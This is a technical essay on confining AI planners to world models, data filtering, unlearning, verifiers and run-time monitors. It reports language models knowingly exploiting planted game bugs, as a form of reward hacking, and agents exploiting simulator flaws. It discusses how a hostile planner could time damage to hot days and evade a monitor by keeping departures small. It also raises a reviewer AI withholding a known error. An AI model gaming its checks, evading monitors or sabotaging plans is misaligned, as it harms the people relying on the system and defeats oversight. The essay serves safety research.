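The policy also shares weights with the model. Its policy head is a small network that reads the simulator's internal representations, and the third phase leaves the simulator's own weights unchanged, which limits where the planner can store new knowledge. But those representations may contain information that never appears in the predicted video, and the simulator has about two billion parameters, so nobody can inspect them the way people can read a domain file. A verifier that looked only at the predicted video could therefore miss information the planner uses.

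Dreamer 4 needed to see the players' actions for only a small part of its data. With 100 hours of recorded actions, it followed actions at least 85% as accurately as it did with all 2,541 hours. Hafner and colleagues hope to train future simulators on general web video. Such a simulator would have much of the broad knowledge that pretraining provides, so confining a planner to it would keep out much less knowledge.

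Policies trained with a similar method already steer real cars. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (*Learning to Drive from a World Model*, 2025) trained a simulator on up to 400,000 minutes of driving video, then trained a steering policy inside it. The policy stayed in its lane in all 24 tests in a separate simulator, while a policy that had only imitated recorded drivers passed 5. About 500 users then drove with policies trained this way for two months. Here too, human driving data was used for more than building the simulator. A network that had learned from human drivers supplied the correct action at each step, and the part of the policy that processes images also learned from real data.

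Goff and colleagues added noise so that the image-processing part can pass on only roughly 700 bits. They did this because visual glitches in an older simulator of theirs revealed how far the simulated car was from the recorded one, and the policy used the glitches to work out the right action. The limit bears directly on confinement because it reduces how much information the policy can get from its inputs, but it doesn't distinguish facts about the road from faults in the simulator.

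### A robot trained in simulation

Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot is often given as an example of training in simulation. The networks that move its arm learned entirely in a physics simulator and needed no further training on the real robot. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the robot won 13 of 29 matches against people it had never played. It beat every beginner and 55% of the intermediate players, and lost to all of the most advanced ones.

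Real play still shaped the training in several ways:

- Each simulated rally began with a ball that a person or a machine had really hit. The first 2,600 starting positions and spins came mostly from 40 minutes of play between people. The team then trained the robot, let it play against people, added the new balls to the data and trained again. Seven such cycles with more than 50 opponents produced 14,200 balls.
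- The team measured the real paddle, table and motors and adjusted the simulator to match. It needed two different settings for the paddle's rubber, one for topspin and one for underspin.
- The real robot tended to hit the ball too far, so the team added terms to the score that corrected this.
- The robot chooses among 17 separately trained skills, using tables of how well each one handles a given ball. Researchers corrected these tables with 91 to 257 real balls per skill.
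- During a match, the robot shifts towards the skills that are working against its current opponent.

The first two items do not necessarily break confinement. The recorded balls and the measurements went into the simulator, so a verifier that used the same simulator would have them too. The other three bypass the simulator. If the robot learns from matches that one of its shots keeps missing, it has information about the real table that the simulator does not contain. D'Ambrosio and colleagues had good reason to use this information, since returns that worked more than 80% of the time in simulation worked less often in reality. They wanted to win at table tennis and had no reason to limit what the robot learned, but the case shows how many ways developers will give a robot real-world information if nothing stops them.

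### The Open Agency Architecture

None of these systems has a world model that covers much of the world. Dalrymple's earlier Open Agency Architecture is a proposal to build one and train a planner in it. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023) describes the proposal in detail. Dalrymple, who goes by Davidad online, proofread the paper.

Language models close to human ability would first write the world model, drawing on millions of scientific papers, and people would check it line by line. The world model would describe the world at several scales, so that molecules would be included when planning a chemistry experiment but not in most other plans. Where scientists disagree, it would include the competing theories, and each plan would be judged by the worst outcome that any of them predicts. Other language models would help people express their requirements formally,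 for example that a plan must not raise anyone's risk of dying.

A reinforcement learning agent would then train in this model. Kolly and Segerie suggest something like MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that plans with a model it has learned. The agent's score would combine the formal requirements. Once the agent performed well enough, a verifier would try to prove that its policy meets those requirements, as COOL-MC does on a small scale. Training would produce several policies, and a formal bargaining procedure would choose among them according to how well each serves the groups affected.

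The design also restricts live inputs. The main policy would not need cameras or other sensors. It would write goals for narrower agents, and its only feedback would be whether they had succeeded. These agents would train in more detailed simulations of small parts of the world model. They would have sensors, but each would work for perhaps a minute before it had to stop. The main policy might run for a week, after which people could replace it.

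Kolly and Segerie list *generators* as an optional part, but using them would break confinement. Generators are pretrained language models that supply the planner's first ideas. These ideas would set the planner's starting weights, which training in the world model would then refine. The planner would therefore begin with knowledge from pretraining, and $I(W;\pi \mid M)$ would no longer be zero. Training in the world model would not necessarily remove that knowledge, since it changes only what affects the score.

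Language models elsewhere in the design are less of a problem. Some write the world model, and the verifier can use the knowledge they put into it. Others would guide the search for proofs, but the verifier would check those proofs anyway.

It is unclear whether the planner could work without generators. Kolly and Segerie point out that MuZero could not handle some games, such as Stratego, and that language models might be needed to get training started. The world model would also have to run fast enough for an agent to practise in it many times, and they knew of nobody who had built such a simulation at any scale. Dalrymple expected the whole model to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, but at least one reader of Kolly and Segerie's account found this very implausible.

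### Adapting a pretrained model instead

By 2024, pretraining had become central to Dalrymple's plans. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the thesis of a research programme at ARIA, a British government funding agency. The programme later changed course. Under the thesis, the planner would start as a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AIs available. A reinforcement learning loop would then turn it into a policy that a verifier could handle, for a single task such as balancing a power grid. The thesis lists several ways to do this, including further training, removing parts of the network, and training a smaller network to imitate the larger one.

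The verifier would be used during training as well as to check the result. In *shielding*, the planner never tries actions in training that the verifier would reject. In another method, the verifier searches for situations in which the policy breaks the specification, and these become additional training examples. The system would also have a backup policy that performs less well but is safe in a wider range of situations, and would switch to it whenever the verifier could not approve the main policy.

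Both training methods are compatible with confinement, because all the verifier's feedback to the planner comes from the world model. The starting weights are not compatible, because they already encode knowledge from outside it. In the power-line example, the frontier model's weights would encode the fact that heat lowers the limit of line A. Training in a world model without temperature would neither reward nor penalise that knowledge, so the planner would probably keep much of it. Making the network smaller might remove some knowledge, but the thesis proposes this to make the policy easier to verify, and the process would not specifically target facts that the world model lacks.

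## Which failures confinement prevents and which remain

A confined planner, for which $I(W;\pi \mid M) = 0$, treats line A the same way whether or not heat lowers the line's limit. It therefore cannot knowingly exploit the model's error, but the error remains in the model, and the planner can still propose a plan that relies on it by accident.

### Why the cheapest plan overloads the line

Suppose electricity costs £20 per MWh over line A and £40 over line B. The town still needs 150 MW, and the model now limits both lines to 100 MW. If line A carries $a$ megawatts, the hourly cost in pounds is

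$$20a + 40(150 - a) = 6000 - 20a, \qquad 50 \le a \le 100.$$

Each megawatt moved to line A saves £20 an hour, so the cheapest plan that passes the check puts 100 MW on line A and 50 MW on line B, and costs £4,000 an hour. Line A's real limit falls to 80 MW in hot weather, so this plan overloads it on every hot day. A random plan, with $a$ equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 100, would have only a 40% chance of overloading it on a hot day. The planner had no information about heat, and chose the overloading plan because it cost the least.

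This happened because the false limit was the only thing that kept the planner from saving more money. If the model had put line A's limit too low, at 70 MW, the planner would have stopped at 70 MW and done no damage. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models*, optimisation favours actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Operators who used random plans to estimate how often the model fails would therefore get too low a figure. They would need to test the kind of plan that the planner proposes.

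Confinement does not help in this example, because the cheapest plan already damages line A as much as a planner that knew about heat could on purpose. Knowledge makes a difference when an error doesn't make plans look cheaper. Suppose the model had also missed that line B's limit drops to 80 MW in hot weather. A planner that minimises cost puts only 50 MW on line B, so it stays within the true limit. A confined planner would overload line B only by accident, but a saboteur that knew about heat could put 100 MW on it on hot days. The verifier would pass that plan, although it costs £5,000 an hour.

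### Exploitation by planners without outside knowledge

Trained agents often exploit simulators without knowing anything about the world outside them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which two teams of agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground, so the seekers learned to climb onto a box and surf on it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that sent the ramps through the wall, where the seekers couldn't use them. The agents had experienced only the simulator's physics, so they had no way to tell its bugs from real physics.

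An early experiment showed the same problem in a world model learned from data. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used a level of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs and the score is how long the player survives. They recorded 10,000 games by a random player, trained a neural network on them to predict what happens next, and then trained a small controller entirely inside that network. In their first attempts, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from firing and even put out fireballs that had begun to form, neither of which is possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber attributed this partly to the controller's access to the network's hidden states, which is like letting a player read the game engine's memory.

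They could make the predictions more or less random with a setting called temperature, and it strongly affected how well the controller did in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random player scored 210 in the real game. At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the model never fired whatever the controller did, so the controller got a near-perfect score there without learning anything useful. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made the model's flaws harder to exploit, but too much made the game too hard to learn. Scores also varied widely from one game to the next. Finding the best temperature took trials in the real game, and strict confinement would rule out basing the choice on them.

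### How common such errors are

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that almost every imperfect model can mislead a planner in this way. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected total score of policy $\pi$ in a world that behaves according to the model $T$, with later steps counting for less. Two models $T$ and $T'$ are *exploitable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

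If $T$ is the real world and $T'$ is the planner's model, then the planner ranks the two policies the wrong way round.

The theorem covers any set of policies that includes some policy together with all small enough variations of it. On such a set, two models are always exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. For each policy, each model has a direction of change that raises its score fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change to the policy raises its score in one model and lowers it in the other, which produces a reversed pair. If they agree everywhere, the two models rank all policies identically. Restricting the set to policies that are close to the best, or to policies with almost no randomness, does not help, because these sets still contain a policy and all small enough variations of it.

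Giving the planner a short list of policies to choose from may not avoid the problem. In the related problem of faulty reward functions, if the list is finite, then under mild conditions there is always a reward function that ranks the policies somewhat differently from the true one without reversing any pair. The 2026 work shows by counterexample that world models come with no such guarantee. In its example, which has two states and three policies, one policy earns the full reward at every step, one earns nothing, and the third earns something in between, however the world moves from state to state. Every world model therefore ranks the three policies identically, so none can differ from the true model in the harmless way that the guarantee would require. The example shows only that the guarantee fails, since nothing in it is exploitable, and nobody yet knows which finite lists are safe.

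A reversed ranking is not necessarily a safety violation, because the model ranks plans by total score, while the safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. Suppose the power station behind line A breaks down more often than the model predicts, and replacement power is expensive enough to make line A the costlier choice. The model would rank a plan with 70 MW on line A above one with 60 MW, even though the 60 MW plan is better. This mistake would waste money, but neither plan would overload a line.

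A plan can also be unsafe without any reversal. If the score counts only the price of electricity, putting 100 MW on line A is the cheapest plan, and the model ranks it correctly. The ranking reverses only if the score also counts damage. With damage of £10,000 for each hour of overload, the plan would actually cost £14,000 an hour on a hot day, compared with £4,400 for a plan that puts 80 MW on line A. The theorem proves only that a reversed pair exists, not that a planner will choose the worse policy or that the difference is large. According to the 2026 work, small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety.

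### How far ahead a planner can safely look

The same work therefore derives a condition that rules out large reversals. It calls two models $\varepsilon$-exploitable if they disagree about which of two policies is better, and each model puts the gap between them at more than $\varepsilon$. The result assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any next event, taken over every state and action. If each later step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, the planner effectively looks $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. There is no reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ as long as this number is at most

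$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the safe horizon is 11 steps. If the model is ten times as accurate, with $\delta = 0.001$, the horizon rises only to about 33 steps.

Shorter planning also seems to help in practice. *WoVR* (2026) trains robot policies in a learned simulator. In long practice runs, prediction errors build up until the simulator shows the robot succeeding at a task it would really have failed, and training then rewards the wrong behaviour. WoVR reduces this problem by starting the practice runs near decisive moments. *Dream-MPC* (2026) plans only a short way ahead and replans at every step. Its predicted scores were close to its actual scores on the task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. That is one simple task, but it suggests that planners don't always exploit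 their models much.

The formula gives no assurance of safety when everyone has missed a fact, because $\delta$ measures the model's worst error anywhere. The model gives a 100 MW load no chance of overloading line A on a hot day, when in fact an overload is certain. If we count a hot day as a separate state, $\delta = 1$ and the safe horizon shrinks to $1+\varepsilon$ steps. An engineer who had never thought of heat could not know this, and might well have estimated $\delta$ as close to zero.

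If the model is exact, $\delta$ is zero and there is no error to exploit. This is true of chess and formal proof, where fixed rules determine whether each step is valid. The program still has to implement the rules correctly, which Gemini's version of gin rummy did not.

### Allowing for more than the model predicts

A modeller who has never thought about heat might still doubt that line A's limit is exactly 100 MW and let it be anywhere from 75 to 100 MW, which moves the model towards a sound over-approximation. The verifier then permits at most 75 MW on line A, and the hourly cost rises from £4,000 to £4,500. Line A is now safe on hot days with 5 MW to spare, although nobody needed to know why its limit varies.

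This works only if the range is wide enough. If the modeller had chosen 85 to 100 MW, the verifier would have passed a load of 85 MW, which is still too much on a hot day. Widening the range for one number also can't make up for a missing mechanism. For example, a hot line might sag into a tree and start a fire, and a model that leaves out this mechanism would not predict the fire whatever limits it allowed. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) similarly argues that adjusting a model's probabilities cannot correct for missing variables or a wrong structure.

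For world models built on physics, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the specification also require plans to stay within conditions where the theories are known to be accurate. That rule would exclude untried loads, but it might not catch this error. If line A had carried 100 MW safely all winter, engineers would count 100 MW as a tried load and allow it in July.

### Monitoring the model during use

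A run-time monitor checks whether events still fit the model, and can catch some errors that no one foresaw. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, designed one for models that allow a range of probabilities. It works like a gambler who bets against the model, starting with a wealth of 1. At each step, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by a payoff $e(x)$ that depends on what happens next, $x$. The bet must be fair, which means that

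$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[e(x)] \le 1$$

for every probability distribution $p$ that the model allows. If the model is right, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. A monitor that raises the alarm at a wealth of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however long it runs.

In one example, an agent moves along a row of cells. The model gives a step to the right a 65% to 85% chance of success, but a wind that the model omits raises the chance to 95%. A bet that multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure is fair, because its expected payoff in the model is at most $0.85 \times 1.1 + 0.15 \times 0.4 = 0.995$. With the wind, the gambler's wealth would grow by about 4.6% per step and would reach 20 times its starting value after about 67 steps to the right. This kind of monitor needs time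 to gather evidence, and some harm could happen first.

Kurečka and colleagues tested their monitor on 925 combinations of environment and model. It missed 5.0% of the runs in which an ideal monitor, with access to the true probabilities, raised an alarm. Two earlier kinds of monitor missed 15.8% and 21.5%. In the environments with unmodelled wind, a version that also used the agent's position caught nearly twice as many mismatches as one that didn't. A monitor's performance therefore depends heavily on what engineers let it observe. Air temperature would help a monitor on the power grid, but engineers who had never thought of heat would have no reason to include it.

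A monitor could still catch the overload if it measured how far line A sags or how much power it loses. After an alarm, the grid could switch to a backup plan with 75 MW on each line. If one day in ten is hot and the alarm comes quickly, the average cost is about £4,050 an hour, compared with £4,500 for running the backup plan all the time. Line A would be overloaded briefly on each hot day, but a conductor takes minutes to heat up, so the switch might come in time. Other systems have less time to react. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle and then cannot stop before hitting it.

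Engineers could also respond to the alarm by adding heat to the world model. A planner that searches the model would use the correction at once, but one trained in the old model would need retraining, because training passes a model's errors on to the policy (*Physical AI*, 2026).

### What confinement still adds

If the widened model is sound, any plan that passes the check is safe whatever the planner knows, so confinement adds nothing. Confinement is useful only against errors that both the safety margin and the monitor miss, and only when the planner can affect whether its plan encounters them.

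Suppose the model still has the fixed limit, 10 of the next 100 days are hot, and the power station behind line A can run at full output on only 10 of the 100 days. A confined planner chooses its 10 days without regard to heat, so on average one of them is hot. A planner that knows about heat and wants to cause damage can choose all 10 hot days. It might also evade the monitor, whose guarantee limits false alarms but not missed departures from the model. It could cause the damage in a single step, or keep each departure too small to detect. A confined planner cannot adjust its plans in this way.

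The confined planner's average of one hot day depends on the model containing nothing related to heat. Demand might peak in hot weather, when people turn on their air conditioning. Because the model includes demand, a confined planner could then save full output for the days of highest demand and overload the line on all 10 hot days, doing as much damage as the saboteur without any knowledge of temperature.

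### When outside knowledge protects

Confinement also removes a safeguard. A well-meaning planner that knew about heat would put 80 MW on line A on hot days, at £4,400 an hour, and 100 MW on other days, at £4,000 an hour. This schedule would cost less than the wide safety margin and would avoid even brief overloads. The planner could also report that the limit in the model was wrong. Dharna and colleagues observe that people respect many unstated rules out of common sense and physical intuition, whereas an AI agent is bound only by the rules its designers built in. Confinement deliberately puts the planner in that agent's position.

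Recent language models have plenty of outside knowledge, but they don't reliably use it this way. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted bugs in five text-based games and left the faulty source code where the models could find it. In Tower of Hanoi, the faulty program let players put a larger disk on a smaller one, which the rules forbid. Twelve models exploited the bugs in about 35% of runs on average, from 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 50% for Qwen3.6-plus. Some wrote out the correct rule in their reasoning before breaking it. In related tests, explicitly forbidding such behaviour made it less common but did not eliminate it.

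These results can support either side. The models often recognised an error and exploited it anyway. But a planner trained from scratch in the faulty Tower of Hanoi program would know no other rules, and would presumably take the shortcut nearly every time because it needs far fewer moves. In some of the other 65% of runs, the language models may have avoided the shortcut because they knew the real rules, though in many they may not have found the bug. Roth and colleagues caution that they could not always tell whether a model had exploited a bug on purpose.

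Whether to confine a planner depends largely on how likely it is to be hostile. In the 10-day example, suppose a planner that knows about heat is a saboteur with probability $p$ and otherwise careful. It would overload the line on $10p$ days on average, while a confined planner whose model contains nothing related to heat would overload it on one day, so confinement is safer if $p$ is above 10%. Real planners are unlikely to fit either type exactly, but the calculation shows why people who trust their AI more may reasonably want it to know more.

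Developers could keep some of the safeguard by giving the outside knowledge to a different AI, which would review the world model but propose no plans. If this reviewer pointed out that line A's limit depends on temperature, engineers could check the claim and add it to the model, where the verifier and the confined planner could use it. A hostile reviewer might not report the error, but it would not choose which days to run line A at full load.

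## Leakage from pretraining data

A planner that starts from a pretrained language model, like one seeded by the generators in the Open Agency Architecture, begins with knowledge from outside the world model. Training it in the simulator for longer doesn't solve this. Write $\pi_0$ for the pretrained model and $\pi_n$ for the planner after $n$ steps of training. Each step depends only on the current weights, the world model $M$ and independent random numbers, so the facts about the world, $W$, can influence $\pi_n$ only through $M$ and $\pi_0$. The data processing inequality then gives

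$$I(W;\pi_n \mid M) \le I(W;\pi_0 \mid M).$$

Simulator training therefore can't add outside knowledge, but it may leave in place all the outside knowledge the model learned in pretraining. It removes a fact only by accident, when an update that raises the score also overwrites the weights that encode that fact. More training removes more facts this way, but developers would not know which ones.

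Experiments suggest that later training leaves most of a model's earlier knowledge intact. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues' finding that *fine-tuning*, or further training on a narrower set of data, typically adds a thin wrapper around a model's existing abilities. An ability that seems to have disappeared comes back quickly with a little training on a task that needs it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) also concludes from earlier research that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a pretrained model has it.

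Developers who still want to use pretraining could try to filter the knowledge out of the data beforehand or remove it from the model afterwards.

### Filtering out a topic

O'Brien and colleagues ran one of the largest public tests of filtering. They wanted models that anyone could download and modify, but that knew little about biology relevant to weapons. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the filter, they used another language model to extract keywords from 24,453 documents on risky biology. The strong filter dropped every document that contained two or more of the keywords, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a final phase that used more specialised text. In a weaker version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase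 and restored about half of them. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about risky biology when they had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues found no noticeable loss on other subjects. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing material, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens. That was over ten times as much as models resisted when developers had suppressed the knowledge after training.

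In another test, closer to what would happen to a planner, they fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. This text has nothing to do with the excluded topic, just as a simulator without temperature teaches nothing about heat. The fine-tuning did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the topic. Models that had learned the biology and then gone through *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a topic, soon lost that protection. So if a pretrained model is going to train in a simulator, filtering its pretraining data looks much more durable than removing the knowledge later.

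Rathi and Radford studied how the effect of filtering changes with model size, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared a filter that removed whole documents with one that removed only the medical words and phrases within them. With the second filter, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With the document filter, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

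Even the finer filter does not reduce the leakage to zero bits, because an unfiltered model with a seven-thousandth of the training has still learned something about medicine. The filtered models' internal representations also distinguished medical words from other words almost as well as those of unfiltered models. Rathi and Radford think this is because the models can separate words they have trained on from words they haven't. A filtered planner might similarly be able to recognise which subjects are missing from its training data.

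*Complete* filtering does reduce leakage to zero in one sense. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) treats the harmful documents $D_H$ as a random sample drawn independently of the safe ones. If the filter catches every harmful document, then $I(D_H;\pi_0) = 0$, so the model's weights reveal nothing about that sample. The paper also notes that the safe documents may still support the harmful task. Confinement requires the planner to have no extra information about the *facts*, which is a much stronger condition than having none about particular documents.

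The same work also shows that an attacker can, with little effort, rearrange a model's weights without changing its outputs. After this rearrangement, the advantage that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* have in resisting fine-tuning can disappear or reverse. Some of that resistance may therefore come from how the weights happen to be arranged, and not only from missing information.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

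Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI removed cyberattack material from the training data of a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing its weights. The model has nearly 3 trillion parameters. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

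Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot saw the model's skill at exploiting software flaws rise steadily during later training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept general coding tasks. The test of this skill uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model chooses.

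Without the cuts, later training raised the score by 57.2 percentage points over Kimi K3, compared with 47.7 points, or 83% as much, with them. The cuts look somewhat more effective if we count failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Either way, most of the improvement did not depend on the material Moonshot removed.

These figures can't tell us how much *knowledge* leaked, because there are at least three possible sources for the remaining skill:

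- **Earlier pretraining.** Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3. It presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about security, and better general training may have taught it to use that knowledge.
- **Material the filter missed.** Programming discussions are full of remarks about bugs and how to fix them, and many of these also explain how to exploit the bugs.
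- **General skill.** A flaw in a program is a consequence of its source code, which the model had in front of it. A good enough programmer could find the flaw without having read anything about hacking.

Only the first two would count as leakage. The third is reasoning that even a perfectly confined planner could do about its own world model. To separate the three, Moonshot would have to pretrain a model from scratch without security material and then give it the same later training. It had little reason to do so because, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), it only wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the overall frontier of hacking ability. Still, the case shows that removing data about a skill may not remove the skill, so developers who want to rule out a particular ability can't rely on a filter alone.

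### Inference from scattered hints

A model can sometimes work out a fact that no document in its training data states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that language models can infer a hidden structure from evidence spread across their training data and then describe it in words. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can arise this way in practice from harmless data that passed a filter.

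The power-line example shows how little might be enough. Suppose a filter removed every document about power lines. The planner could still read that an electric current warms a wire, as in a toaster, and that metal expands when it warms, which is why railway tracks buckle in summer. It could also learn from geometry that a wire of length $L + d$, hung between two points $L$ apart, sags by about

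$$s = \sqrt{\tfrac{3}{8} L d}.$$

If the points are 300 m apart and the wire sags by 6 m, then $d$ is about 0.32 m. Warming the wire by 50 °C, at a typical expansion of 20 millionths per degree, adds roughly another 0.30 m to $d$, and the sag grows to about 8.4 m. This estimate ignores the wire's elasticity, but it still suggests that a heavily loaded line might touch a tree on a hot day. A model could reach this conclusion from what it learned about toasters, railways and geometry, which no sensible filter would remove from the training data.

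A confined planner can make inferences too, but only from the world model. If the world model doesn't contain the fact that metal expands when heated, the planner can't reason from it. Pretraining is a danger because the text describes a single connected world, where almost every fact leaves traces in documents about something else.

### Transfer from a teacher model

Developers often train one model on the output of another, and a filter may find nothing wrong with that output. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises experiments in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, but had it only continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student model trained on those lists sometimes became fond of cats too, although the lists never mentioned them. The researchers call this *subliminal learning*. They found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o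 and GPT-4.1, and also showed it in an open model from Alibaba. Another group found it in one of Google's open models.

It's unclear how much this matters for confinement, because fondness for cats is a habit rather than a fact about the world, and these students were language models that had already been pretrained. The 2026 work also attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small number of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, developers could avoid the problem by using a different method. The work studied open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

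Imitation can also pass on knowledge in a more ordinary way. One option in Dalrymple's 2024 thesis is to train a small network to imitate a frontier model. Suppose the frontier model has learned about heat and produces 10,000 example schedules for the grid. If the schedules include dates, they may assign less power to line A in July. The small network would copy the pattern and so acquire part of the missing fact. A filter that searches for mentions of temperature would find none, because the schedules contain only dates and megawatts. To keep the planner confined, developers would have to exclude everything a pretrained model produced, however harmless it looked, unless it went into the world model.

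### Mislabelled and misdated documents

Language models trained only on text from before a certain date are a good test of how well filtering can work, because a date is about the simplest criterion a filter could have and any knowledge of later events must be a leak. Researchers build such models partly to test forecasting on past events whose outcomes are not in the training data. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several. TiMaGPT is a series of twelve small models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022, and the Ranke-4B models have cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English written before 1913.

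Later knowledge still got into some models of this kind. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that sometimes writes "Digitized by Google", a notice that the company adds to the books it scans. Another model, with a cutoff of 1930, showed knowledge of the president in 1936. The Google notice is harmless, but it shows that a document's date doesn't necessarily apply to all the text in the file. A reprinted book may carry its original date but include a preface written decades later.

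Training a pretrained model to follow instructions can reintroduce knowledge that was kept out of the pretraining text, because the example conversations used in this training contain modern knowledge if they were written recently. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) therefore applies the date limit to the conversations as well as to the pretraining text. Its screening instructions are to judge whether someone could have produced the whole conversation using only knowledge available before 2000. This is harder than checking a date because it requires knowing what people knew in 1999.

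Filtering by topic is harder still, because unwanted text is often embedded in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned basic French from short phrases in a few of its English training documents. Filters that catch more of the unwanted text also tend to remove more harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* can catch 98% of the hazardous biology documents, but then more than half of the documents it flags are harmless.

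A filter that catches 98% of the documents it targets may still leave many behind. Suppose a collection has 500 million documents and one in 100,000 explains that heat lowers the capacity of power lines. Of those 5,000 documents, 100 get through, and a capable model might need only one to learn the fact. Shilov and colleagues tried to keep Spanish out of a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Filtering lost much of its effect when even a few Spanish stories remained.

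Developers would also struggle to find out after training what outside knowledge had leaked in. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a study in which methods for detecting whether a document was in a model's training data did barely better than chance. The study's models were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text.

### Removing knowledge after training

*Unlearning* is further training meant to erase a topic from a model. One leading method, RMU, pushes the model's internal representations of the topic towards random values while preserving its other representations. The model then does badly on the topic but tends to recover quickly.

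Shilov and colleagues compared this with a method that plans for the removal from the start. They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted topic. Documents labelled as belonging to the topic can change only that part, and after training the developers set it to zero. Unlabelled documents on the topic also tend to change mostly the reserved part, so the method copes better with labelling errors than filtering does. It slowed training on general knowledge by about 6%. The researchers used it to remove biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia, and then measured how much biology text the model needed to get back to normal:

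| Method | Biology text needed to recover |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out medicine, chemistry and earth science too | 92 million tokens |
| Reserving part of the network and deleting it | 92 million tokens |

Rathi and Radford found a similar gap in their largest models. After unlearning, a model needed 13 times fewer tokens to recover than one trained with the finer of their two filters. Their results suggest the gap widens as models grow.

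Other experiments give very different numbers. In *DETER* (2026), a filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered one. Training the model against medical text during pretraining raised this to 2.09 million, which was still just 0.010% of the text used in pretraining. The models, topics and tests differ too much for a direct comparison with *Deep Ignorance*, but 300 million tokens is not a general measure of how long filtering lasts. Filtered models of biological sequences can also regain lost abilities. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that Evo 2, whose developers had excluded viral genomes from its training data, improved at some potentially dangerous tasks after fine-tuning on them.

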